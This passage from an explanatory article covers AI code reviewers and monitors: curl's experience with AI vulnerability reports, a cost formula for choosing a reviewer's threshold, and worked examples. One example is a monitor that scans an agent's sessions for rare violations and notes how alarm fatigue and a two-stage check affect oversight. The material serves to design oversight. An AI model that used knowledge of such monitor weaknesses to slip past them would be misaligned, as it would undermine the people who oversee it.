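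The completely wrong report came with a proposed change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Even the true reports took a lot of work, because they were long and described faults that no user had run into. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so minor.

Stenberg is more positive about models that review changes before they become part of curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he says that these models regularly find problems that the team fixes, and that the code would be worse without them. The models work alongside human reviewers and don't replace them.

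### Choosing a threshold

A reviewer can be made stricter or more lenient in several ways, such as changing the confidence or severity a finding needs, or the number of reviews that must agree. To choose between settings, a team can take these steps:

1. Measure the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at each setting, on clean and flawed items from its own work.
2. Estimate the base rate by having someone carefully inspect a random sample of incoming items, including ones that the reviewer passed.
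3. Estimate the cost of a false alarm, including the time to check it and any damage from acting on it, and the cost of a miss.
4. Calculate the total cost at each setting and choose the lowest.
5. Calculate the false share at that setting and ask whether people would keep reading the findings.

If a false alarm costs *C*(false) and a miss costs *C*(miss), the average cost per item is

(1 − π) × *f* × *C*(false) + π × *m* × *C*(miss)

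A stricter setting is worth using when

fall in miss rate / rise in false-alarm rate > [(1 − π) / π] × [*C*(false) / *C*(miss)]

The right-hand side grows quickly as flaws become rarer, so a setting that works well for common bugs may be far too strict for rare violations. Both worked examples below use the same invented reviewer, with three settings:

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
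| Lenient | 1% | 20% |
| Middle | 5% | 8% |
| Strict | 20% | 4% |

#### A gate for code changes

Suppose the reviewer decides whether code changes can be merged, and 100 of every 1,000 changes have a bug. A false alarm takes up 15 minutes of a developer's time, and a missed bug leads to five hours of later work.

| Setting | False alarms | Missed bugs | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 | 20 | 102 |
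| Middle | 45 | 8 | 51 |
| Strict | 180 | 4 | 65 |

The middle setting is cheapest. About a third of its rejections (45 of 137) would be false, but developers may accept that if each finding includes an input they can run.

With the same assumptions about lost time, Farrag's explain-and-fix prompt would lose about 24 more minutes per 100 submissions than the verdict-only prompt, but it would also supply about ten diagnoses. So the longer prompt is worth using if each diagnosis saves a developer more than about two and a half minutes, as long as nobody applies a fix without testing it.

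#### A monitor for rare violations

Now suppose the reviewer monitors an agent's sessions, and 10 of every 100,000 contain a serious violation. Checking an alarm still takes 15 minutes, but missing a violation is as bad as losing 200 hours.

| Setting | False alarms | Missed violations | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 2.0 | 650 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 0.8 | 1,410 |
| Strict | 20,000 | 0.4 | 5,080 |

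The lenient setting now has the lowest cost, even though a miss costs 40 times as much as in the first example. But only one in every 126 of its alarms would be a real violation, so staff may stop checking them carefully. That would raise the cost of a miss in a way the table doesn't include.

A second automatic check can change which setting is best. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the reports of real flaws, at every setting of the first check. The total would then be 573 hours at the lenient setting, 407 at the middle one and 522 at the strict one. Since the second check removes most of the false alarms, the first check can be stricter. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has a similar two-stage design.

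These figures depend on how many hours a missed violation counts for, which is often a guess. Without the second check, the middle setting has a lower total than the lenient one once a miss counts for more than about 830 hours. A team that can't agree on a figure can calculate a break-even point like this one and decide only whether the real figure is above or below it.

A small test isn't enough when violations are rare. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 clean transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would raise 1,000 false alarms in the example above. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms.

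### What to state in a report on a reviewer

Someone who has to decide whether to use a reviewer needs the following information about its test:

- the exact model, its settings, the full prompt and the answer format, including whether the reasoning comes before the verdict
- the number of different clean and flawed items, and how the testers established that they were clean or flawed
- the false-alarm rate and the miss rate as separate figures, with the counts behind them and confidence intervals
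- the base rate in the test, the base rate expected in use, and the false share at each
- what counted as a false finding, and how the testers classified trivial, ambiguous and overrated ones
- who or what checked the findings, and how often a second judge agreed
- how many times the reviewer examined each item, how the results were combined, and how often repeated answers differed
- what any later filter removed, including the real flaws it discarded
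- how long people spent checking findings, and how often acting on a false one damaged sound work
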